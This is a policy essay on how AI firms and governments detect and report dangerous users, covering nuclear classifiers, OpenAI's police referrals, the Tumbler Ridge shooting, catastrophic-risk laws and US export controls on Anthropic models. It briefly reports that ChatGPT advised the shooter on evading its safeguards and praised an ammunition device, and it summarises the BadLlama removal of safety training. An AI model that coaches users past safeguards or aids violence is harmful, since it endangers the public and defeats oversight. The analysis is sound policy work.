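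Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that by November 2024 the NNSA was testing whether Anthropic's model, Claude, would reveal sensitive nuclear information. The NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that separate worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones. The list worked much like a tear line, because engineers could use it without learning all the secrets behind it.

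Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories. The company tested it on more than 300 artificial prompts so that the agency did not need to see real users' conversations. NNSA staff checked whether the classifier judged these prompts correctly and helped refine it, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the aim as distinguishing a scientist with questions about reactors from a spy looking for weapons secrets.

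Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports 96% accuracy for a classifier in preliminary testing, which would be about a dozen mistakes on 300 prompts. That figure is hard to apply to real traffic, where nearly everyone asking about nuclear physics is harmless. Even if half of the 300 prompts were harmless and the classifier flagged none of them, its true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 2%. At that rate, a million harmless conversations about nuclear topics would produce 20,000 false alarms, and staff would have to find any real bomb-maker among them.

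The early results on real conversations are encouraging by Anthropic's own assessment. By August 2025, the company was running the classifier on Claude's traffic as part of its wider system for finding misuse. The specialist knowledge therefore came from an agency that deals with mass-casualty threats, but the alerts went to a company system that also looks for other misuse. Anthropic planned to share the method with competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

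The partnership shows that a mass-casualty agency can contribute expertise to a company without taking over its monitoring. The arrangement would be harder to copy for biology, because thousands of students and doctors have good reasons to ask how a virus spreads, while few people outside a weapons programme need to know how to shape a plutonium core. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological threats as an area for further research and doesn't assign them High and Critical levels, so even on nuclear weapons the companies don't follow one standard.

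### When a company calls the police

Closing an account protects the company's service, but somebody else has to find out whether the user is dangerous. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes how a conversation can reach the police:

1. Automated systems flag a conversation or account.
2. Trained reviewers read it in context and decide whether the user has broken the rules or may commit violence.
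3. Staff investigate the more serious cases further, using structured criteria, and may consult mental-health and behavioural experts.
4. If they find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies law enforcement.

The same test of imminent risk applies to a shooting, a bombing and a biological attack. Someone who plans to shoot a person tomorrow meets it, but someone who is slowly learning to grow a pathogen may be a year from an attack. That is long enough for an investigation to prevent the attack, and waiting until the risk is imminent would waste most of that time. OpenAI's account also has no separate route for CBRN cases, such as a call to the FBI's WMD coordinators.

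OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. The company gave no breakdown by outcome or place, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), and no figure for an earlier quarter. Rijo (2026) noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that this leaves no baseline for comparison. OpenAI has promised a first full report in early 2027. Until then, nobody outside the company can tell whether the referrals included any suspected mass-casualty plot, or how many of the people referred were harmless.

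Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more common. US law requires online services to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit organisation that passes reports to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, about 21,000 a month, compared with about 70 police referrals a month in the third quarter. The gap partly reflects how common each problem is, and computers can recognise a known image more reliably than a violent intention. But companies must also by law report this material to a single organisation, while each company sets its own test for referring a suspected plotter to the police.

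Governments can also ask companies for data. OpenAI received 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. In the previous six months it had received ten and disclosed data in response to one, according to a report by OpenAI. An agency has to suspect somebody before it can make such a request, so these requests don't help when only the company has noticed a plotter.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

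On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,000 in British Columbia, Canada. Six of them died at the secondary school. She injured about 25 others and then killed herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier because of conversations about gun violence but had not told the police.

About a dozen OpenAI employees had debated the case, and some had urged the company's leaders to alert the police, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Süddeutsche Zeitung's *OpenAI sperrte Konto der Kanada-Verdächtigen acht Monate vor Amoklauf*. OpenAI decided the account did not meet its threshold for a referral. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, as Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reported.

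O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. In June 2025 reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning". She wrote that the company had since relaxed its criteria, because a dangerous user may not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and would now refer the same account to the police. She dated the change to several months before the letter, so it may well have come before the shooting, but she did not mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria.

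She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising banned users had missed. The company found it only after Van Rootselaar's name became public. A ban is weak protection against a determined user. If the company bans a user without telling the police, that user can start again with little chance of anyone noticing.

The old test seems too strict under the threshold formula. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that society values each life at $10 million and a needless investigation costs $50,000. Eight deaths are then a loss of $80 million, and an investigation is worthwhile once the chance of an attack passes about 1 in 1,600, or about 1 in 160 if the police would stop only one attack in ten. The old test, "credible and imminent planning", requires far more certainty than that. But this calculation leaves out the harm to innocent users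 whom the police visit because of something they wrote in private, and to others who stop asking for help because they fear such a visit.

It is also unclear whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge mass*). An opinion article in Diario Las Américas, *Lo dicho a la inteligencia artificial puede llegar a la policía*, counters that the police already knew Van Rootselaar. They had visited her home over mental-health concerns, and had once taken guns from it and returned them to their legal owner. They had never taken the shotgun used in the home or the main gun used at the school. The article also warns that a teenager writing a violent scene and a killer starting to plan one may write the same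 sentences.

That objection is strong against a rule to report every violent conversation, but it is weaker here because trained reviewers had read the messages and some were worried. Detectives could also have compared the messages with what they already knew about the household, which OpenAI's staff couldn't do. Later press reports make the conversations look worse. According to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026), *Mother Jones* magazine reported that ChatGPT had praised a 3D-printed ammunition device that Van Rootselaar had made, and advised her on how to avoid ChatGPT's safeguards.

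OpenAI refused to give British Columbia the shooter's chat history, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. It is also contesting an order from the provincial privacy commissioner to hand over documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI has asked the court to keep the full chat history sealed, arguing that publication could harm the police investigation. The province and the school district want only the sensitive parts blacked out.

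By late November, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits in a California federal court over the shooting. Mediation had failed earlier in the year, and David Eby, then the province's premier, said OpenAI had walked away from it (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). The plaintiffs say two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

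On 18 November, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the cases. It argues that the US constitution protects conversations with a chatbot as free speech and that it had no duty to warn the police, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). A 1976 court ruling requires psychotherapists in California to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens, but OpenAI says it should not be held to that standard (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). It also denies that ChatGPT is a "product" under product liability law, and says that none of the more than 10,000 messages it counted mentioned the school. A hearing on OpenAI's request to move the litigation to British Columbia is due on 17 December.

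If the plaintiffs win, AI companies will have a financial reason to refer more users to the police, and probably to refer too many, because a needless police visit burdens the user and the police rather than the company. A victory for OpenAI would leave each company to decide whom to refer unless legislators act.

Canada's Bill C-34, which the federal government introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to be open about their thresholds for reporting a user who intends to harm someone, according to Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation to make social media services* (2026). A new Digital Safety Commission could issue guidance on when to contact the police, and companies that broke the law could face penalties of up to 20 million Canadian dollars or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Mondaq's *New Digital Safety Regime Raises The Bar For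 Social Media Platforms*). The bill would make it easier to compare companies' thresholds. Eby wanted a federal law to go further and set one compulsory reporting threshold for all AI companies.

### What the laws count as catastrophic

California's and New York's laws on catastrophic AI risk would not cover a shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act was amended to be similar to SB 53 and takes effect in January 2027. The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

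| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train the model | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption |
| Scale of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident | The same | No fixed number |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
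| Time limit for reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's definition requires a certain kind of cause as well as a certain amount of harm. The model must materially contribute to the harm by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, by escaping the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition excludes harm from information already public in a similar form.

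The shooting in Tumbler Ridge meets neither part of this test, since about 33 people were killed or injured and the killer used guns. Even a gunman who killed 500 people with a chatbot's advice would not meet it, because of the weapon. US criminal law takes nearly the opposite approach, defining weapons of mass destruction broadly enough to include a pipe bomb. A narrow definition keeps the special rules from spreading to ordinary cases, but it leaves companies free to decide how to handle many lethal threats.

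Fraud can be catastrophic under California's SB 53, which regulates the companies that build AI models, because theft under the law includes theft by deception. But the model would have to commit the fraud without meaningful human oversight and cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A criminal who used the same model to write a million scam letters would fall under fraud law instead. The federal wire fraud statute, which applies to the fraudster, has no minimum loss and allows up to 20 years in prison.

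The EU's definition is much looser. A systemic risk must come from a model's high-impact capabilities, be able to spread at scale, and have a significant effect on the EU market because of the model's reach or its foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Companies have to assess and reduce such risks, test their models and report serious incidents. A single death can make an incident serious, so the EU might learn of cases that California's law would not cover.

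None of these three laws makes an intelligence service or a specialist WMD unit the main recipient of reports. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with wildfires, floods and earthquakes, and New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers. Both agencies can build expertise in AI, but they will have to compete with the companies they oversee for specialists. If danger is imminent, California's law also lets the company report to a police or public-safety agency.

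The larger gap is in reporting, because these laws set special duties for dangerous models but don't require companies to report dangerous customers. California's list of critical safety incidents covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries after somebody steals a model or its developer loses control of it, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. It doesn't cover a customer who repeatedly asks how to make nerve gas and gets refused. A DNA company would call the FBI about such a customer, while an AI company can close the account without reporting the customer and still comply with these laws.

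Enforcement is less divided than the definitions. California's attorney general enforces both SB 53 and the state's consumer-protection laws, which require no minimum number of deaths. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. A company can thus face heavy legal pressure over ordinary misuse even when nothing meets the definition of a catastrophe.

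### Models that anyone can download

All the account-level controls depend on the company running the model on its own computers. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer can't see conversations with those copies, so it can't ban users or report them to the police. It also can't recall the copies if it later discovers a danger.

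Users can also change the copy. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* that they had removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. They retrained it on examples of harmful answers until it stopped refusing. A filter that runs alongside the model is even easier to remove, because the user can run the model without it.

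One argument for relying on ordinary enforcement comes from the critical review of OpenAI's framework. It considers biological, chemical and cyber misuse comparatively low-stakes for models that stay on a company's servers, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse first and the company can then withdraw the model. That is plausible for scams and many cyberattacks. It is less reassuring for a biological weapon, where the first misuse anybody notices might be the attack itself, and it doesn't apply to weights that are already public.

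Capability thresholds still work for open models if the developer applies them before release. In 2025, before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that even this version did not reach the High level. The test was more realistic than checking whether the normal model refused harmful requests, but it measured only what OpenAI's staff could achieve with the methods of the time.

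Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions, removed texts related to biological threats from the training data of fairly small models. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material. They could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt, so this method doesn't stop a model from helping someone who already has the right documents.

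The Californian and European laws cover developers of open models if the models are large enough. The EU exempts many open-source models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. However, developers can't see the logs of a model running on a stranger's computer, whatever the law requires of them. If a plotter used a model this way, the earliest warning would have to come from someone else, such as a chemical seller, a DNA company, a bank or a worried relative.

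## National-security powers over AI models in 2026

California chose an emergency office to receive reports on catastrophic AI risk, and New York chose a financial regulator. The federal government instead used the mass-casualty track. In June 2026 it asked an intelligence agency to judge which AI models are unusually good at hacking, and ten days later it used an export-control power to bar foreigners from two models. Officials took both steps because of cyberattacks, although governments had built this track mainly to counter nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

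### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Under its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks. The process has four steps:

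1. Several agencies develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and set a threshold for designation.
2. A developer asks whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold. The NSA's director decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the cyber agency CISA.
3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
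4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

Developers can decline to take part, and this part of the order does not authorise a compulsory licence for releasing a model. Earlier drafts set 90 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

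Keeping the tests classified prevents developers from training a model to do well on them. But outsiders can't judge whether the threshold is sensible or whether the NSA applies it equally to every company, whereas AI companies at least publish the thresholds in their own policies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had completed the voluntary framework by early August. The White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

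The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It uses software flaws to break into foreign systems, so a model that finds such flaws would be valuable to its spies. The order allows for limits on how the government uses a model during the access period, but leaves the details to the framework.

The designation covers only hacking. A model that could help someone grow a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Cyberattacks don't fit neatly into either track, because a ransomware gang seeking money may use the same software flaw as a foreign military trying to shut down a power grid.

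The order's clearinghouse for software flaws suits this overlap because a patch keeps out criminal gangs and foreign militaries alike, so nobody has to work out first which track an attacker belongs to. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 30 days to set it up, and AI companies and infrastructure operators could choose to join. It is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm which are real, decide which to fix first and distribute the patches. Gold Eagle, the Treasury clearinghouse that industry groups later worried about, appears to be the result.

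A separate section on crime directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, or to commit other crimes during a break-in. It cites existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. It does not cover a fraudster who uses AI only to write convincing letters.

The order has no procedure for passing information between the prosecutors and the NSA's testers. Prosecutors learn which AI abilities criminals use, and that information would help the NSA decide what to test. Agencies have to carry out the order with money Congress has already appropriated, and the White House budget office is to look for existing grants that could support AI tools for finding software flaws.

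### The memorandum of 5 June

Three days later Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which mainly concerns the government's own use of AI in defence and intelligence. It replaced President Biden's October 2024 memorandum, which had required the Energy Department to develop tests of whether AI models add to nuclear and radiological risks. The public text of the new memorandum has no such requirement, although a classified annex was due within 90 days.

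The new memorandum addresses part of the secrecy problem Hersman describes. It gave the NSA's AI Security Center and several departments 120 days to develop partnerships with willing AI companies. The agencies may share threat intelligence with a company, test its systems jointly, and help it vet its staff and improve data-centre security. The main purpose is to protect American models from theft and copying, but a company with vetted staff and a regular contact at the NSA could also more easily receive a warning about a terrorist group.

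Agencies must also plan a reserve of AI specialists from outside government, much as the Nuclear Emergency Support Team borrows its scientists.

Other provisions could make companies more cautious. Agencies must ensure that no supplier can disable or change an AI system the military depends on without government approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence. The exception for threat intelligence is useful because a company in a dispute with the Pentagon may still be the first to see a dangerous user.

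### The Fable and Mythos order

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, his department's notice to a single company that it needs a licence for a named item or transaction. The letter required a licence before Anthropic supplied its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models to any other country or to any "foreign person", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Both products used the same underlying model, but Fable was open to the public, while Mythos had some safeguards removed and went to a smaller group.

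These letters are an established tool of the mass-casualty track. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department can use them when it finds that a transaction may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. It has fairly regularly used them for sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. In those cases, the exporter knows who the customer is and can stop the shipment.

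Anthropic had a much harder task because the letter covered people abroad and foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not the user's nationality. Many people also reached the models through another company's software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that a business might break the rule if its internal tools automatically sent a foreign employee's request to one of the models.

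According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user. The company therefore shut down both models for everyone, including Americans.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time without details of the security concern. The company understood that officials were worried about a reported way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but it considered the bypass narrow and no reason for a recall. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new model releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law.

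The government gave a fuller explanation a month later. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He said such assessments were the job of CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. He would neither confirm nor deny a press report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models before the letter went out.

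Both accounts could be true, since the government may have had test results it didn't show Anthropic. Without those results, nobody outside can judge whether the danger justified the shutdown. The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security notes that some observers suspected the administration of targeting the company, though nobody has produced proof.

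The restrictions ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable remained blocked. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, which makes sense if officials cared more about who was using a model than about its filters. On the same day another AI developer said it was limiting the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

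The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable started becoming available again the next day.

### Whether a chatbot's answer is an export

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export regulation also lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China. Mayer Brown's lawyers think the models' reported abilities gave the worry about foreign spies some factual basis, but they know of no precedent for using that regulation against every foreign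 person in the world.

A more basic objection is that using Fable isn't an export. Under the regulations, an export to a foreigner inside the United States requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Fable users receive neither, because they only get answers to their questions and the model's weights stay on the company's computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it also treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. Mayer Brown adds that Congress is considering a bill to let the bureau control remote access, which suggests that the bureau doesn't already have that power.

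The government could answer that using a model can amount to taking it. In distillation, a competitor sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from a finished program. Programmers can do this with difficulty, yet giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export.

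That reply seems strong, though no court has tested it. Distillation also takes far more questions than an ordinary user would ask, so a limit on heavy use would target it more precisely than a ban on all foreigners.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested instead that a single answer could be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. This theory comes closest to the original purpose of export controls, because it would cover an answer that explained how to build part of a weapon. But Lutnick's letter applied to both models in full and named no controlled items that their answers might help to develop.

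Legion Legaltech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The government withdrew the order a week later, so the court may no longer have a reason to decide that question. If so, the next company to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty about the department's powers.

### A tool for goods applied to a service

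Speed was the letter's one great advantage over ordinary law-making. Anthropic shut off the models the day the letter arrived, while a new law might have taken months or years. A service is also easier to withdraw than goods, because the seller still controls it after the sale.

Otherwise, export controls were poorly suited to an online service. An export official normally considers one buyer, one item and one stated use, but an online service may have hundreds of millions of users who sign up with little more than an email address. Suppose 100 million of them are foreign and an identity check turns away 99.9%. The other 100,000 would get in, and each of their conversations might count as an illegal export. A cautious company would shut the service down, as Anthropic did.

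Nationality was also a poor predictor of danger, and export controls do little to stop domestic criminals. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American planning to attack a hospital's computers could have kept using Fable, while security staff at a British hospital would have lost access.

Anthropic and its customers bore almost all of the burden. An agency that suffers almost none of the harm from a false alarm will tend to act on weaker evidence than it should. Review by other departments might have corrected this, but Kessler said that is-informed letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. At the same hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing public rules that applied equally to everyone.

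The tool is weakest against models whose weights are already public, because the export regulations exempt software that its developer has made widely available. The developer of such a model would have a stronger claim to this exemption than Anthropic. The government can therefore punish a company that keeps control of its model more easily than one that releases the weights.

The episode also changed the voluntary framework in the order of 2 June. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow it. The framework may work better with a threat behind it, because a developer otherwise has little reason to accept a delay that its competitors avoid. But the threat makes participation voluntary only in a narrow sense and rests on a contested reading of the law.

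Meanwhile, Kessler's bureau was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Keith Self, a Republican member of the committee, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of funding more enforcement. More enforcement staff could pursue smugglers and front companies but would not settle what counts as exporting an AI model.

### The Super Intelligence Force

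On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. The name follows an order of 29 September that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the group, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office.

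This brings the two tracks together, since Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies and Ferguson's commission protects consumers from fraud and deceptive business practices. None of the four leaders comes from the Energy Department or the health agencies, which have much of the government's expertise on nuclear and biological threats. The Department of Homeland Security was by then breaking up its WMD office.

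The Force will review how agencies learn about AI-related hacks, failures and bypassed safeguards, and recommend improvements, according to Townhall (2026), a conservative news site. Its first report is due within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. The review could help connect companies that notice dangerous users with agencies that could investigate them. But a task force can't change the laws that limit what a company may disclose, or what an intelligence service may share with a consumer regulator. The announcement also put an intelligence chief in charge of the government's dealings with consumer and religious groups. This will worry people who think spying and domestic regulation should be kept separate.

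The Justice Department has since created its own task force, the Super Intelligence Task Force, which it announced on 5 November, based on a memorandum of 13 October. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* lists the FBI and the department's fraud and national-security divisions among the members. They will coordinate cases against foreign governments, criminal organisations and fraudsters alike, and be the department's main contact with Clayton's group.

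If the task force asks, prosecutors are supposed to notify it when they open an AI-related investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. If one office were investigating a fraud ring and another a foreign intelligence operation, and both cases involved the same stolen AI accounts, the task force could spot the connection and keep the two offices from undermining each other's investigations.

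The memorandum lets prosecutors skip the notice in an emergency and says the process should not slow cases down. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts some delay anyway. There is reason to take that seriously, because officials turned the Reno procedures of 1995, which were modest rules on contact between agents and prosecutors, into a barrier. The task force also learns of a case only after somebody opens one, so it can't help with a user whom only an AI company has noticed.

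In early December, members of the administration met six companies that had signed a voluntary accord on AI safety on 29 September, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to have its own safety-monitoring team and an outside auditor in place by the end of 2026. The companies also promised minimum standards by 31 January 2027 for internal controls meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The published commitments don't mention reports about dangerous customers.

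### The guidance of 16 October

On 16 October, the standards institute NIST, the NSA and CISA published guidance that reflects the same concern about AI systems that act on their own. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting (National Law Review, 2026).

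The guidance defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator has set. An example would be an agent that makes an unauthorised payment while testing accounting software. If a criminal tricks the agent into making the payment, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it doesn't count as a control incident. A customer asking a model to help with a poison doesn't count either. The definition therefore leaves out most of the misuse relevant to either track.

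Its methods could still help in dealing with misuse. The agencies advise companies to keep logs that nobody can alter, to pause similar agents after an incident and to check that new controls would have caught the original failure. They also ask companies to record near misses, events that almost became incidents. These records are especially valuable for rare disasters, because an office with no attacks to study can still learn from near misses.

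After meeting any legal duty to report, companies can send details of control incidents and near misses to the NSA and to CAISSI, as CAISI is now called. This gives companies federal recipients with technical expertise, which the state laws do not provide. A similar voluntary channel for users who repeatedly seek help with weapons would need different rules, because those reports would be about people. National Law Review's lawyers think courts may use the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct. If courts do, companies will have a financial reason to follow the practices even without a law.

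### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has put research on both kinds of misuse into one organisation, the AI Security Institute, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and funded by it. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. When ministers renamed it in February 2025, they added a criminal-misuse team to work with the Home Office on problems such as fraud and AI-generated images of child abuse.

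Other teams study how AI could help with chemical and biological weapons or with cyberattacks. The institute's partners include the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the armed forces, and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | NSA for hacking; CAISSI more broadly | AI Security Institute |
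| How testers get access | Mostly by agreement with companies | By agreement with companies |
| Who works on AI-enabled crime | Justice Department task force, FBI, FTC | The institute's criminal-misuse team with the Home Office; police |
| Who can restrict a model | Commerce Department, on a contested reading of export law | The institute has no such power |

The British arrangement saves effort because the teams working on fraud and on weapons can share engineers and access to a model. If one team finds that a safeguard fails when a user splits a request into harmless-looking parts, it can tell the other directly. The institute also studies models rather than individual users, so its teams can share most of their findings without exchanging files on innocent people.

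That limits what the institute can do about an actual plot. It doesn't watch customers' conversations, make arrests or decide which suspects the police should investigate. It also can't order a company to hand over a model, delay a release or pay a fine. Companies may be more open with testers who can't punish them. Hersman makes a similar argument about shared threat data. But if the institute found a serious danger and the company disagreed, it would have to persuade the company or ask ministers to act under another law.

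The institute also depends on decisions in Washington. Anthropic's June statement lists it among the testers that spent weeks probing Fable's safeguards before launch. Under the plain wording of Lutnick's letter, British government testers counted as foreign persons, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to let them continue.

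## Expert proposals for and against a dedicated AI track

Lutnick's letter cut off American customers as well as any foreign spies, which gives critics of national-security control over AI an example to cite. But the letter was an attempt to deny people access to a model, and a dedicated track wouldn't necessarily have that power. It might only test models, read intelligence and examine suspicious cases. Experts often treat denying access and creating separate institutions as one question, although several of them would accept one and reject the other.

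### Threat assessment and denial

In late 2024, most work on AI safety consisted of checking companies' products. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) argue that governments also need to find out what "the worst people in the world" might do with the most advanced models. Unlike product testers, who examine models that companies plan to sell, threat assessors also have to consider models that nobody sells, such as one that a hostile state has trained on its own military data.

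To do this, government scientists and their contractors might have to build some dangerous models, much as vaccine researchers handle lethal pathogens in high-security laboratories. Companies have little commercial reason to do this work and lack the classified intelligence that would guide it.

The two jobs still overlap, because both need many of the same tests and engineers from the same companies. Zelikow and colleagues therefore accept Britain and the United States' decision to put civilian AI institutes in the lead, with links to the intelligence services, and don't ask for a sealed-off agency. They would keep the threat assessors at arm's length from regulators but let the assessors pass on relevant findings.

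Private companies would do most of the work, since governments can't match their money or staff. Zelikow and colleagues want contracts that depend less on annual budgets, which would partly protect the work from the uncertainty that unsettled the CWMD Office. They think the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, already provides enough authority. But they also say that governments would have an interest in the profits of the companies they rely on. That would be awkward for an assessor, because reporting a serious danger could hurt the company that does the assessor's work.

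Their default would be to keep a leading model's weights unpublished until someone independent has tested it. They expect such limits to slow the spread of dangerous abilities but not prevent it. They argue that governments will need threat assessment even more if the limits fail, so their case for a specialist institution doesn't depend on the limits working.

Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google and one of the essay's four authors, also co-wrote a paper that relies much more on denial. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes three methods, borrowed from WMD control, for keeping the most dangerous AI abilities away from terrorists and small rogue states. Governments would track advanced AI chips as they track enriched uranium. Companies would guard model weights like weapons secrets. AI services would detect and refuse malicious requests, as gene-synthesis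 companies refuse orders for known pathogens.

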